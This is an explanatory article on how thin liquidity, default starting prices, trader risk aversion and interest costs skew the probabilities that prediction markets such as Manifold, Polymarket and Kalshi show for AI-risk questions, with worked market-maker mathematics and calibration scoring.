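# How thin liquidity and default starting prices distort AI risk prediction markets

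## How prediction markets and forecaster surveys arrive at a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 37 cents, people read that price as a 37% chance of the event. The modern form dates from 1988, when a University of Iowa market predicted the vote shares in the US presidential election better than opinion polls did. Today Polymarket and Kalshi run real-money markets on elections, sport, inflation and much else, while Manifold runs play-money markets on almost any question its users write. All three list questions about artificial intelligence (AI).

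AI is a natural subject for such markets because there are few statistics on how often a new kind of machine causes a catastrophe. Researchers also put these questions to panels of forecasters, who state probabilities without trading. Both methods produce a percentage, but they arrive at it differently and so are prone to different errors.

### What a contract price means

One small AI contract on Manifold concerns Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It resolves to Yes if xAI releases version 0.3 or higher by 31 December 2026, as confirmed by an xAI announcement or coverage in major technology news outlets. Each Yes share then pays one unit of currency; otherwise, each No share does.

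Suppose Yes costs 0.37, so No costs 0.63. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 0.13 on each Yes share and buys. A trader who puts it at 20% expects to gain 0.17 on each No share and buys those. Yes purchases push the Yes price up and No purchases push it down, until no trader with money left expects to profit from buying either share.

An FAQ on prediction markets on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues for trusting the market price. If a well-known expert were consistently more accurate than the market, anyone could profit by betting on the expert's numbers, and those bets would move the price towards the expert's estimate. This works only if the potential profit is large enough to be worth pursuing. The same FAQ describes a market on the site Futuur that gave only a 75% chance that humans would not reach Mars by 2024, when the blogger thought the chance was about 100%. The market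 held only about $100, so correcting the price meant tying up $100 for a year to make about $33, and the blogger chose not to.

Even in a market with plenty of money, the price may differ from traders' average belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory, starting from a 2006 model by Charles Manski. In that model, each trader cares only about expected profit and stakes everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. We can assume for simplicity that all traders have the same amount of money. At a Yes price of *p*, a dollar buys 1/*p* Yes shares or 1/(1 − *p*) No shares. The numbers of Yes and No shares must be equal, which happens only when a fraction *p* of the money is on Yes.

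A price of 0.37 therefore means that people who put the chance above 37% hold 37% of the money. It doesn't show how far above 37% their estimates are, so the average belief, weighted by money, could be anywhere from about 14% to about 60%. For a price *p*, the low end is *p*², which occurs when those people are all just above the price and everyone else puts the chance at zero. The high end is 2*p* − *p*², which occurs when those people are all certain and everyone else is just below the price.

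Later models narrow that range by making traders more cautious. Gjerstad in 2004, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz in 2006, showed that price equals average belief if traders size their bets to maximise the logarithm of their wealth and if beliefs spread symmetrically around the average. A 2017 paper by He and Treich showed that the result fails for every other risk preference in the standard family that includes the logarithm. The usual reading of a price as a probability is therefore a reasonable approximation under known conditions, although the average belief can itself be wrong.

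### Order books and automated market makers

Polymarket and Kalshi use an order book, a public list of offers. A trader can post an offer to buy or sell at a chosen price and wait, or accept the best offer already on the list. If the list is empty, the trader can only post an offer and wait. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the bid–ask spread. In Polymarket's example of how shares are created, one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because the two offers add up to $1, the exchange turns that dollar into one Yes share and one No share. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes the same pairing.

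Manifold adds an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone by a fixed formula. Trades go first to any offers that other users have posted and then to the program. The program trades from a pool of money that starts as the fee the question's creator paid. A larger pool makes the price harder to move. In a sample trade from Manifold's documentation for programmers, a bet of 10 units on Yes moves the probability from 53.0% to 57.3%.

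Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play money they cannot convert to cash. New users get 1,000 mana free. Manifold argues that traders compete for prestige instead of money, and cites sports betting and internal markets at companies such as Google as cases where play money produced useful forecasts. Creating a yes/no market costs only 50 mana, which is one reason Manifold has such a wide variety of questions, but also means that a market can exist with very little mana in it.

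### Where the first number comes from

An automated market maker has to quote a price before anyone has traded. This starting price comes from the market's creator or from a default. People who open a yes/no market through Manifold's programming interface must supply a probability between 1 and 99%, according to its documentation as of February 2026. In *Keep giving market creators more tools* (July 2025), a Manifold user who wanted to open a market at 71% complained that the website expected creators to open at 50% and then trade the price up. In a 2024 copy of Manifold's source code, the file *create-market.ts* also uses 50% if no other number is supplied.

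Questions with several answers also have default starting prices. If exactly one answer can win, the answers start at equal probabilities. The Manifold user Eliza gives the example of a market with three answers that opens at 33% each in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025). If the answers are independent, so that any number of them can come true, the 2024 code in *create-answer-cpmm.ts* starts each newly added answer at 50%. The same AI disaster could thus open at 50% as a yes/no question or as one of ten independent answers, but at 10% if only one of the ten can win.

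Traders can correct a careless starting price, but they need mana and a reason to trade. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an old help page, advises sponsors to check that the price is roughly right before they add money to the pool, because the price takes more mana to move when the pool is bigger. The amount needed depends on the pool's formulas.

An order book has no default starting price, so a new Polymarket contract has no price until traders post offers and two of them match. The early percentages are still partly arbitrary, because they depend on offers that may reflect one person's guess and on the site's rule for turning a list of offers into one percentage. As of May 2026, Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, it displays 37%, though it may not be possible to trade at that price. When the spread exceeds 10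 cents, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, however old that trade is.

Kalshi displayed the last traded price as the probability, at least in the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied. In their example, a contract on whether monthly US inflation in April 2025 would exceed 0.3%, a trader on 7 May 2025 could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72 cents. Offering No at 72 cents is equivalent to bidding 28 cents for Yes, so the spread was 4 cents, which is why the two prices added up to $1.04. Kalshi displayed 28%, the last traded price, while Polymarket's rule would have produced 30% from the same offers. Kalshi's current help page gives no display rule, so the practice may have changed since. Kalshi cautions in *Price Graph* that the percentages on its charts are not absolute probabilities.

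A two-point difference hardly matters for an inflation forecast, but it matters more for an AI catastrophe that traders price at 2 or 3%. In a quiet market, the last-trade rule can be off by more than two points, because the headline probability doesn't change until somebody trades, even if buyers and sellers moved their offers weeks ago.

### Volume, depth, spread and number of traders

Websites usually advertise a market's volume, the total money traded so far. Volume differs from depth, which is the money needed to move the price by a given amount at a given moment. An invented order book for a real-money version of the Grokipedia contract illustrates the difference.

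| Side | Price of Yes | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 48¢ | 2,000 |
| Sellers | 40¢ | 500 |
| Buyers | 34¢ | 300 |
| Buyers | 22¢ | 1,000 |

The highest bid is 34 cents and the lowest ask is 40 cents, so the spread is 6 cents and the displayed midpoint is 37%. A trader can buy all 500 shares offered at 40 cents for $200. That raises the lowest ask to 48 cents and widens the spread to 14 cents, so under Polymarket's rule the display switches to the last trade and rises three points to 40%. Starting from the original order book, a trader could instead spend $198 on 300 No shares at 66 cents, which would use up the bids at 34 cents and lower the display three points to 34%.

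Someone can raise the midpoint even more cheaply by posting an offer to buy ten shares at 39 cents. This risks at most $3.90 and raises the midpoint to 39.5% without any trade.

Suppose that 900 people have traded this contract and that its volume is $250,000, most of it from one busy week last winter. Neither figure can fall, and both would be the same if every offer in the table came from a single account, or if the table were empty. A thin market is one with little depth, few traders or a wide spread, any of which can occur despite a large volume.

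Real order books can be lopsided as well. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, sellers offer 5,010 Yes contracts at 74 cents, while buyers want 75,000 at 71 cents. A trader would need about $3,700 to buy every Yes contract offered at 74 cents, but $21,750 to fill every bid at 71 cents by buying No contracts at 29 cents each. In the inflation market, only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents and $3,336 worth at 33 cents, so buying through the second price took about a hundred times as much money as buying through the first.

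Manifold records the same quantities separately. Its documentation includes a sample record for a play-money market on Tesla's share price, with a volume of 21.5 million mana, a liquidity of 100,000, 501 traders and a starting probability of 50%. The volume can be 215 times the liquidity because the same mana can be traded repeatedly.

Most contracts trade far less than the famous ones. Bürgi and colleagues collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found a median volume of $8,982, against an average of $526,245 in the top tenth. They had already dropped contracts with a volume under $1,000 or a final spread above 20 cents, so the thinnest markets are missing from their data.

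### Forecasts without trading

In a survey, each participant writes down a probability without trading, and the organisers combine the answers by some rule. For AI questions, the participants are often AI researchers or superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The rule for combining forecasts can affect the result as much as the choice of forecasters. If five forecasters put the chance of some AI disaster at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60%, the mean is 19.4%, mostly because of the last forecast. The median, the middle answer, is 10%, and would stay at 10% if the last forecaster said 99%. Some researchers prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives a probability of about 12%.

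Metaculus, a forecasting website, works like a continuous survey. Users enter probabilities, revise them when they like and earn points for accuracy. Its headline figure for a yes/no question has long been a median of users' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus can also hide that figure when a question is new, so that early forecasters can't copy it.

Forecaster surveys and Metaculus have no market depth or bid-ask spread, and a rich or confident person cannot gain extra influence over a median forecast by staking more money. However, a median also gives someone who knows a great deal little more influence than someone who guessed. A one-off survey cannot reflect new information after the organisers close it, and Metaculus forecasts become outdated when users forget to update them.

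### Calibration and scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about one in ten contracts priced at 10% should pay out. Bürgi and colleagues checked this on Kalshi by plotting the share of contracts that won at each price from 1 to 99 cents. The share broadly rose in line with the price, but it departed systematically at the extremes. Contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes cost too little, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Such a check needs many resolved questions, because a single contract, such as one on human extinction, cannot be well or badly calibrated on its own.

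Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything. If 20% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and perfectly useless for telling them apart. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

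The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If five AI contracts stand at 60, 30, 20, 10 and 10%, and only the first event happens, the squared gaps are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.062. Always forecasting the base rate of 20% would have scored 0.16. The Brier skill score is the improvement on that benchmark as a fraction of the benchmark, where 0 means no improvement and 1 is perfect. Here it is 1 − 0.062/0.16, or about 0.61.

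If the last contract instead stays at its default price of 50%, its squared gap becomes 0.25, the Brier score rises to 0.11, and the skill score drops to about 0.31, half of what it was, because of one neglected market out of five. The benchmark is a little unfair to forecasters, since nobody knew the base rate of these five events beforehand. The raw Brier score makes forecasters look good on rare events. If 2% of a set of disasters happen, forecasting 2% for each one scores 0.0196, which looks excellent but requires no insight.

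Two empirical questions about AI markets remain. The first is whether their prices are biased, meaning they err in a consistent direction, such as towards 50% or towards overpricing unlikely events. The second is whether their prices adjust slowly, so that a price that would eventually be right stays wrong for weeks or months.

A single price isn't enough to tell whether a market is biased or slow to adjust. If a contract stands at 40% when good evidence supports 15%, traders may still be moving it down from its default starting price, or they may have stopped there for good. Researchers can detect bias from records of resolved contracts, but they can detect slowness only by tracking how a price moves after news or after someone deliberately pushes it.

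The *Astral Codex Ten* blogger once spent 200 mana to push a Manifold market from 5% to 95%. The market was on whether the site's co-founder, Austin Chen, would face a felony charge, and other traders returned it to 5% within an hour. But 95% was obviously absurd, and few questions about AI risk have such an obvious answer.

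## What market-maker formulas do to the starting price

An automated market maker's starting price stands until someone pays to move it. The market maker's formula determines how much moving the price costs and how much a trader with a better estimate can expect to earn by doing so. Most of the theory concerns the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003. Manifold uses a different formula, the constant-product rule, which treats small probabilities in much the same way. Neither formula applies to the order books on Polymarket and Kalshi.

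### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe LMSR through a cost function. If traders hold $q_Y$ Yes shares and $q_N$ No shares, the cost function is

$$C = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

and a trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter. The price of Yes is the cost per share of a very small purchase, which is the derivative of *C* with respect to $q_Y$:

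$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

Before any trades, the share count on each side is zero and the price is 50%. A sponsor who wants a different opening price can start the count as though traders already held some shares on one side.

Now suppose a trader thinks the price is too high and buys No shares, which leaves $q_Y$ unchanged. By the price formula, the bracket in the cost function equals $e^{q_Y/b}/p$, so $C = q_Y - b\ln p$. Lowering the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ therefore costs

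$$b\,\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

The same algebra gives the number of No shares the trader receives. Subtracting the cost from their payout if the event fails leaves a profit of

$$b\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

With *b* = 100, moving the price from 50% to 5% costs a trader 100 × ln 10, or about 230. The trader gets 294 No shares and profits by about 64 if the event doesn't happen.

The sponsor loses whatever traders win in total. The sponsor's worst case is *b* ln 2 in a yes/no market that opens at 50%, which is about 69 here, and *b* ln *N* in a market with *N* equally priced answers. Opening the yes/no market at 5% raises the worst case to about 300, which the sponsor could lose if the event happens. A sponsor who worries mainly about the largest possible loss thus has a financial reason to open at 50%, even when that is a poor estimate. But opening at a poor estimate increases the average loss.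 If the true chance is 2% and traders move the price there, the sponsor expects to lose about 60 after opening at 50%, but only 1.2 after opening at 5%.

### Why small probabilities are the last to be corrected

The table shows the cost of lowering the price in stages when *b* = 100. The last column assumes the trader stops at the correct probability.

| Move in the Yes price | Cost | Profit if the event fails | Expected profit |
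|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 5% | 230 | 64 | 49 |
| 5% to 2% | 92 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 2% to 1% | 69 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 230 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The cost of lowering the price depends on the ratio between the old and new prices, so each tenfold reduction costs 230. The profit if the event doesn't happen depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities that it won't, and 98% is hardly more than 95%. A trader who thinks the probability is 2% and finds the price at 5% has to spend 92 to move it to 2%, with a 98% chance of making 3.1 and a 2% chance of losing the 92. The expected profit is about 1.2, a return of 1.3%, compared with 21% for the trader who moved the price from 50% to 5%.

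Even a trader who believes from the outset that the probability is 2% has little reason to move the price all the way there. Moving it from 50% to 2% costs 322 and has an expected profit of about 59.5. Stopping at 5% costs 230 and has an expected profit of 58.3. The last three percentage points account for more than a quarter of the cost but add only about 2% to the expected profit.

A price that is too low is much easier to correct. If the price is 2% and a trader believes the probability is 5%, buying enough Yes shares to raise the price to 5% costs 3.1 and has an expected profit of 1.6, a return of more than 50%. A small friction, such as a fee, the effort of reading the resolution criteria or a better use for the money, will therefore deter traders who would lower a price from 5% to 2% well before it deters those who would raise it from 2% to 5%. For contracts that run for years, lost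 interest adds to the friction. The price in a thin market on an unlikely AI catastrophe can therefore stay a few percentage points too high even if every trader is rational.

Raising *b* multiplies costs and profits equally, so the percentage return stays the same. With *b* = 1,000, moving the price from 5% to 2% costs 916 and has an expected profit of 12. That may attract a trader who would ignore an expected profit of 1.2, provided they have 916 to spare.

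### The constant-product rule

Under the constant-product rule, the market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two share counts constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

Suppose the pool starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so their product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader who wants to lower the price to 5% pays 336 units of currency. The market maker converts this into 336 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which then has 436 of each. It then gives the trader 413 No shares, leaving 23 in the pool, which brings the product back to 10,000. The price is now 5%, because 23 of the 459 shares in the pool are No shares. If the event doesn't happen, the trader makes a profit of 77.

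Moving the price further, from 5% to 2%, costs another 264, for an expected profit of 3.2 if the true probability is 2%. The return is 1.2%, almost the same as under LMSR, but the trader needs nearly three times as much money.

Part of that difference comes from the size of the subsidy, since the sponsor of this pool can lose up to 100, compared with 69 in the LMSR example. If we raise *b* to 144 so that both sponsors risk 100, LMSR costs 332 for the move from 50% to 5%, about the same as the constant-product rule, but only 132 for the move from 5% to 2%. Chen and Pennock found that, for the same maximum loss, LMSR has more liquidity near 50%, while what they called a logarithmic utility market maker has more near 0 and 100%. In a yes/no market, the equations for the logarithmic utility market maker reduce to the constant-product rule. They also proved that no market maker in a broad class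 can have more liquidity than another at every price without risking a larger loss. Correcting an overpriced contract on an AI catastrophe means moving its price toward 0, where the constant-product rule's extra liquidity makes the correction more expensive.

Manifold changed the rule so that a market can open at any probability without a lopsided pool. Instead of the plain product, it holds constant a weighted geometric mean, in which the weights are the creator's opening probabilities. With *Y* Yes shares and *N* No shares in the pool, and an opening probability *w*, the constant quantity and the price are

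$$Y^{w}N^{1-w} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \frac{wN}{wN + (1-w)Y}$$

When the pool has equal numbers of each share, the price is *w*. The sponsor can lose at most the amount paid into the pool, whether the market opens at 50% or at 5%.

The opening price also affects how much later traders must spend to move the market. If a creator puts 100 in the pool and opens at 5%, the next trader can lower the price to 2% for 146. If the creator opens at 50% and then trades the price down to 5%, the next trader pays 264 for the same three-point move. A starting pool of 100 is realistic for a small market, since the creation fee that filled the pool was 100 mana when Manifold introduced the weighted rule in 2022.

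### How far a cautious trader moves the price

The analysis so far assumes that traders care only about expected profit and have enough money to act on their beliefs. Such a trader moves an LMSR price all the way to their own belief. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) point out in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* that the final price is then just the last trader's opinion. This removes the influence of the starting price, but also that of everyone else's beliefs.

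Most people are more cautious than that. The final shares a trader buys before the price reaches their belief have almost no expected profit, yet each one adds to the loss if the trader is wrong. In *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, Karimi and Dimitrov prove that a risk-averse trader always stops somewhere between the current price and their belief, and stops farther from their belief when *b* is larger. Their result covers yes/no events and almost any form of risk aversion, for traders who consider only the current trade and never run out of money. The trade reveals whether the trader's belief is above or below the old price, but an observer can't work out the belief itself without knowing how cautious the trader is. Traders who enjoy risk push the price past their beliefs.

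Abernethy and colleagues calculate exactly where the trader stops, under a more specific assumption. Their traders have exponential utility, which means that their attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. A single number then describes each trader's risk tolerance, τ. Someone with a risk tolerance of 10 would just about accept a coin toss to win 10 or lose 5. The result is simplest in log-odds, ℓ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at 50% and −3.89 at 2%. One trade moves the log-odds from $\ell_0$ to

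$$\ell_1 = \frac{b}{b+\tau}\,\ell_0 + \frac{\tau}{b+\tau}\,\ell_{\text{belief}}$$

Karimi and Dimitrov cite 1993 estimates by Babcock and colleagues for gambles of up to $100, which correspond to risk tolerances between about $22 and $5,000. Suppose a market opens at 50% with *b* = $100, and one trader believes the true probability is 2%. With a risk tolerance of about $5,000, the trader lowers the price to 2.2%. With a tolerance of about $22, the trader lowers it only to 33%, but would lower it to 6.5% if *b* were $10.

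Only the ratio of *b* to τ matters in this formula, so a price that barely responds to trades could reflect a large subsidy or risk-averse traders. *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* (Hassoun, 2026) therefore uses one combined risk–liquidity parameter to model how much prices respond.

### Where the price settles

One might hope that later traders finish the job. They do so only in part. If traders with exponential utility and fixed beliefs can return as often as they like, Abernethy and colleagues show that the price settles at a weighted average. For LMSR, in log-odds, it is

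$$\ell^{*} = \frac{b\,\ell_0 + \sum_i \tau_i\,\ell_i}{b + \sum_i \tau_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the belief of trader *i*. The starting price counts as though it were the belief of one more trader, whose risk tolerance is *b*.

Suppose ten traders all believe 2% and each has a risk tolerance of 10. The table shows where the price settles.

| *b* | Market opens at 50% | Market opens at 10% |
|---|---|---|
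| 1 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 8.7% |

With *b* = 100, the traders stop wanting to trade while the price is still more than six times the probability they all believe is right. If the same market had opened at 10%, perhaps because it was one of ten answers, the price would have settled at 4.5%.

The price falls below 12.5% before settling there. The first trader lowers it from 50% to 41%, and after all ten have traded once, it is 8.4%. The early traders bought No shares when they were cheap, so they now hold more than they want at the new price. When they return, they sell some, and the price rises. A chart of this market would show a rapid correction followed by a partial reversal, although no news had arrived and no one had changed their mind.

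If each trader comes only once, the price after every trade is a combination of the starting price and the beliefs of everyone who has traded so far. Chakraborty and Das prove this in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* without assuming exponential utility. The price stays between the lowest and highest of these values, and it rises or falls with each of them. In the cases they worked out, the weight of the starting price shrank as more people traded, and they conjecture that it always does. In a market with five traders, it may not have shrunk very much.

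### Three sources of forecast error

These results describe what happens when *b* is too large for the traders in the market. A very small *b* has a cost as well. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, presented in 2017, separate the two problems by splitting the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

$$p_{\text{true}} - p_t = \underbrace{(p_{\text{true}} - \bar p)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\bar p - p^{*})}_{\text{market-maker bias}} + \underbrace{(p^{*} - p_t)}_{\text{convergence error}}$$

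Here $\bar p$ is the price traders would reach by trading only with each other, $p^{*}$ is the price they would settle at when trading with the market maker, and $p_t$ is the price after *t* trades.

Sampling error arises because a limited number of traders each have an imperfect estimate. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traders, as long as their errors are independent and average zero. This is an optimistic assumption for AI risk, where many traders read the same few reports and blogs. The choice of *b* does not affect sampling error.

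Market-maker bias, the pull of the starting price, grows roughly in proportion to *b* while *b* is small. In the example with ten traders, it is about 0.08 percentage points at *b* = 1 and 0.8 points at *b* = 10.

Convergence error is how far the price still has to move. Each trade removes a roughly constant fraction of it, and that fraction is smaller when *b* is small. An example with two traders who disagree can show why. They take turns in a market that opens at 50%. One puts the probability at 2% and the other at 40%, and both have a risk tolerance of 10.

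With *b* = 1, the first trader moves the price to 2.8%, the second moves it to 33%, the first moves it back to 3.6%, and so on. The price eventually settles at 11.4%, close to the 10.4% they would have reached without a market maker. This takes many trades because a few shares are enough to swing the price, and the traders need much larger opposing bets before both are content. Each trade closes only 9% of the remaining gap in log-odds, compared with 91% when *b* = 100. With *b* = 100, the price is steady after the first two trades, but at 41%, which poorly summarizes the traders' beliefs of 2% and 40%.

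A steady price is weak evidence that traders agree with it. More liquidity limits how far the latest trader can move the price, but when traders are cautious, it also keeps the price closer to where it started.

Dudík and colleagues checked their results in simulations with ten traders and five possible outcomes. When the market closed after relatively few trades, a larger *b* gave a smaller combined error from bias and convergence. When trading continued for longer, a smaller *b* did better. In their LMSR simulations, one measure of the remaining distance, roughly the square of the convergence error, should take about 160 trades to fall tenfold at *b* = 0.07 and about 1,150 trades at *b* = 0.01. (These values look tiny because each trader's risk tolerance was only 1.)

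They also compared a single LMSR market covering all the answers with separate yes/no LMSR markets for each answer. At the same *b*, the separate markets had a larger bias, up to twice as large. Each separate market opens at 50%, so the opening prices of five mutually exclusive answers add up to 250%, and traders have to spend money to bring the total down to 100%.

To keep the bias constant, a sponsor should raise *b* in proportion to the traders' combined risk tolerance, which Dudík and colleagues compare to the total cash the traders are willing to spend. So a platform that gives every new question the same liquidity will have the largest bias on the questions with the fewest or most cautious traders. Karimi and Dimitrov propose choosing the largest *b* that satisfies two limits, one on the sponsor's loss and one on how far a trade by the most cautious trader can fall short of their belief.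 Sponsors rarely know in advance how many traders there will be or how cautious they are, which is why people in the field have described setting *b* as an art.

All these results on bias and convergence assume exponential utility, fixed beliefs and traders who optimise one trade at a time, and they leave out budgets.

### Traders who are short of money

A trader with a small budget can't move the price far, even if they are certain and willing to risk all of it. Under the LMSR cost formula, spending an amount *B* on No shares lowers the price from $p_0$ to $p_0 e^{-B/b}$. With *b* = 100 and a 50% start, a trader with 100 to spend can lower the price only to 18.4%. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Devanur and colleagues, 2015) examines these limits and when several traders with the same belief have as much influence as one trader with their combined budget.

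Abernethy and colleagues argue that when people trade in many markets from a single budget, those with bad information can do only limited damage before they run out of money, while those with good information can expect to grow richer and gain influence. This process depends on markets resolving, and a question about AI catastrophe by 2100 would resolve too late for the process to improve its price.

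Sethi and Vaughan (2016), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, are more optimistic about markets in which traders have limited budgets and can return repeatedly. They prove that the price always settles if traders are risk-averse, keep their beliefs fixed and optimise one trade at a time. In their simulations, it settles close to an ordinary weighted average of the traders' probabilities and the starting price. Each trader's weight equals their budget, and the starting price's weight equals the sponsor's worst-case loss.

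In Sethi and Vaughan's main simulation, five traders had budgets between 10 and 20 and beliefs between 0 and 100%. The market opened at 50% with *b* = 20, so the sponsor's worst-case loss was about 14, roughly one trader's budget. Over 100 runs, the final price differed from the weighted average by less than one percentage point on average. When they left the starting price out of the weighted average, the difference rose to 2.3 points. The effect of the starting price became negligible as the number of traders increased to 50.

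For an AI market with *b* = 100 and a 50% start, the sponsor's worst-case loss is 69. If ten traders each have a budget of 100 and believe the probability is 2%, the weighted average is 5.1%, and with 100 such traders it is 2.3%. Both results are much more encouraging than the 12.5% in the earlier example, mainly because these traders are willing to risk far more money relative to *b*. If their combined budget were only 100, the weighted average would be about 22%.

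The approximation is also less reliable at small probabilities. Sethi and Vaughan found that when the average belief was very low or very high, final prices tended to be more extreme than that average, the reverse of the usual favourite–longshot bias. If we treat the ten traders with 100 each as a single trader with 1,000 and logarithmic utility, the price settles at about 3% rather than 5.1%. An automated market maker can therefore have two opposing effects, keeping a price too close to 50% because of where it started and pushing it further from 50% than a simple average of beliefs.

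The starting price can still push the final price outside the range of the traders' beliefs. In one of Sethi and Vaughan's examples, one trader puts the probability at 55%, the other puts it at 40%, and the market opens at 64%. The price settles at 55.8%, above both traders' estimates. Sethi and Vaughan prove that this can't happen if the starting price lies within the range of the traders' beliefs. A default of 50% on an AI catastrophe may well lie outside that range.

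Their approximation was best when traders had logarithmic utility or were slightly more cautious, and it got worse as the simulations moved away from that range. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, have since proved convergence results for risk-averse traders under a design that includes several existing kinds of automated market maker. But convergence alone doesn't make the final price an average of beliefs. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, stress that interpreting the price as an average requires restrictive assumptions about risk preferences and how prices form.

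### Traders who learn from the price

The traders in these models ignore each other's opinions. If they learn from each other instead, prices can in theory be much better. Johari and Moallemi, with a co-author, study risk-averse traders who each have some private information and manage their holdings over time. The market combines all their information, as long as their holdings settle down and prices respond smoothly to trades. According to Sethi and Vaughan, results of this kind require traders to start from the same prior belief and differ only in what they have seen. Under that assumption, risk aversion makes a bad starting price slower to correct but doesn't prevent the correction. People who disagree about AI risk after years of reading the same arguments don't fit the assumption well.

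The starting price can also affect the final price when traders learn from prices. Abernethy and colleagues consider traders who care only about expected profit. Each has a separate sample of evidence, all of the same size, and treats the current price as a summary of the evidence behind it. The final price is then a simple average of the starting price and what each trader's sample suggests. If the market opens at 50% and the samples of ten traders average 2%, the price ends at 6.4%. It stays above 2% because the traders treat the default starting price as evidence, not because they are cautious or short of money.

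## Why distant and catastrophic events are hard to price

Correcting the price of a distant event can tie up money for years. Over five years, money in a savings account at 4% interest grows by about 22%, and few bets against unlikely events return that much. Contracts on human extinction are even harder to price because nobody could spend the winnings from a correct bet that it will happen.

### Prices that nobody gains by correcting

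Suppose all traders correctly put the chance of an AI disaster within five years at 2%, care only about expected profit, and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. The Yes price is 10%, five times the true probability. Betting against the disaster means buying No at 90 cents for an expected payout of 98 cents. But 90 cents invested elsewhere would grow to $1.09 in five years, so nobody buys No and the price stays at 10%.

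Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out the general rule. Let *g* be the amount that a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the resolution date. A trader who believes the probability is *q* gains by buying Yes only if the price *p* is low enough, and by buying No only if it is high enough:

$$\text{buy Yes if } p < \frac{q}{g} \qquad\qquad \text{buy No if } p > 1 - \frac{1-q}{g}$$

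In the example, *g* is 1.04⁵, or about 1.217. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if the Yes price is below about 1.6%, and buying No only if it is above about 19.5%, so any price in between can persist. The table shows how this range changes with the waiting time and interest on positions.

| Years to resolution | Yearly return elsewhere | Yearly interest on positions | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays above |
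|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | None | 1.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 4% | None | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4% | 3% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% | 1.5% | 28% |

The rows with interest assume that the platform pays interest on the market value of the shares, that the price does not change, and that traders reinvest the interest elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the range closes completely if the platform pays the same rate that traders could earn elsewhere. It stays wide for a trader who could instead earn 10% a year in the stock market.

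Without interest on positions, the range of prices at which a trader has no reason to buy either Yes or No is 1 − 1/*g* wide, whatever the trader believes. For five years at 4%, that is 17.8 percentage points. If a trader puts the probability at 50%, the range extends about nine points either way. If a trader puts it at 2%, nearly all of the range lies above 2%, because a No share costs far more than a Yes share, so its buyer forgoes more interest. Even someone certain that the disaster won't happen has no reason to buy No while Yes is below 17.8%.

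This makes the starting price matter more. If an automated market maker opens the five-year contract at 50%, traders with plenty of money and no fear of risk will lower the price to 19.5% and stop. If it opens at 5%, they will leave it there. The range of prices that traders have no incentive to correct narrows as the resolution date approaches, so they eventually correct a careless price, but a price of 10% can stand for nearly three of the five years before buying No becomes profitable.

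A commenter on *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that traders needn't hold their shares until the market resolves. If other people will soon notice the same mispricing, the price will move and an early buyer can sell at a profit. This works when news is about to change many minds, but not when everyone already agrees that the price is wrong and is waiting for the same date to act.

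### A contract on the Second Coming

One real example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Bettors staked about $3.3 million on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), and Yes traded at around 3% for part of the year. By the formula above, a trader who is certain of No and can earn 4% elsewhere should not buy No on a one-year contract when Yes is priced below 3.8%.

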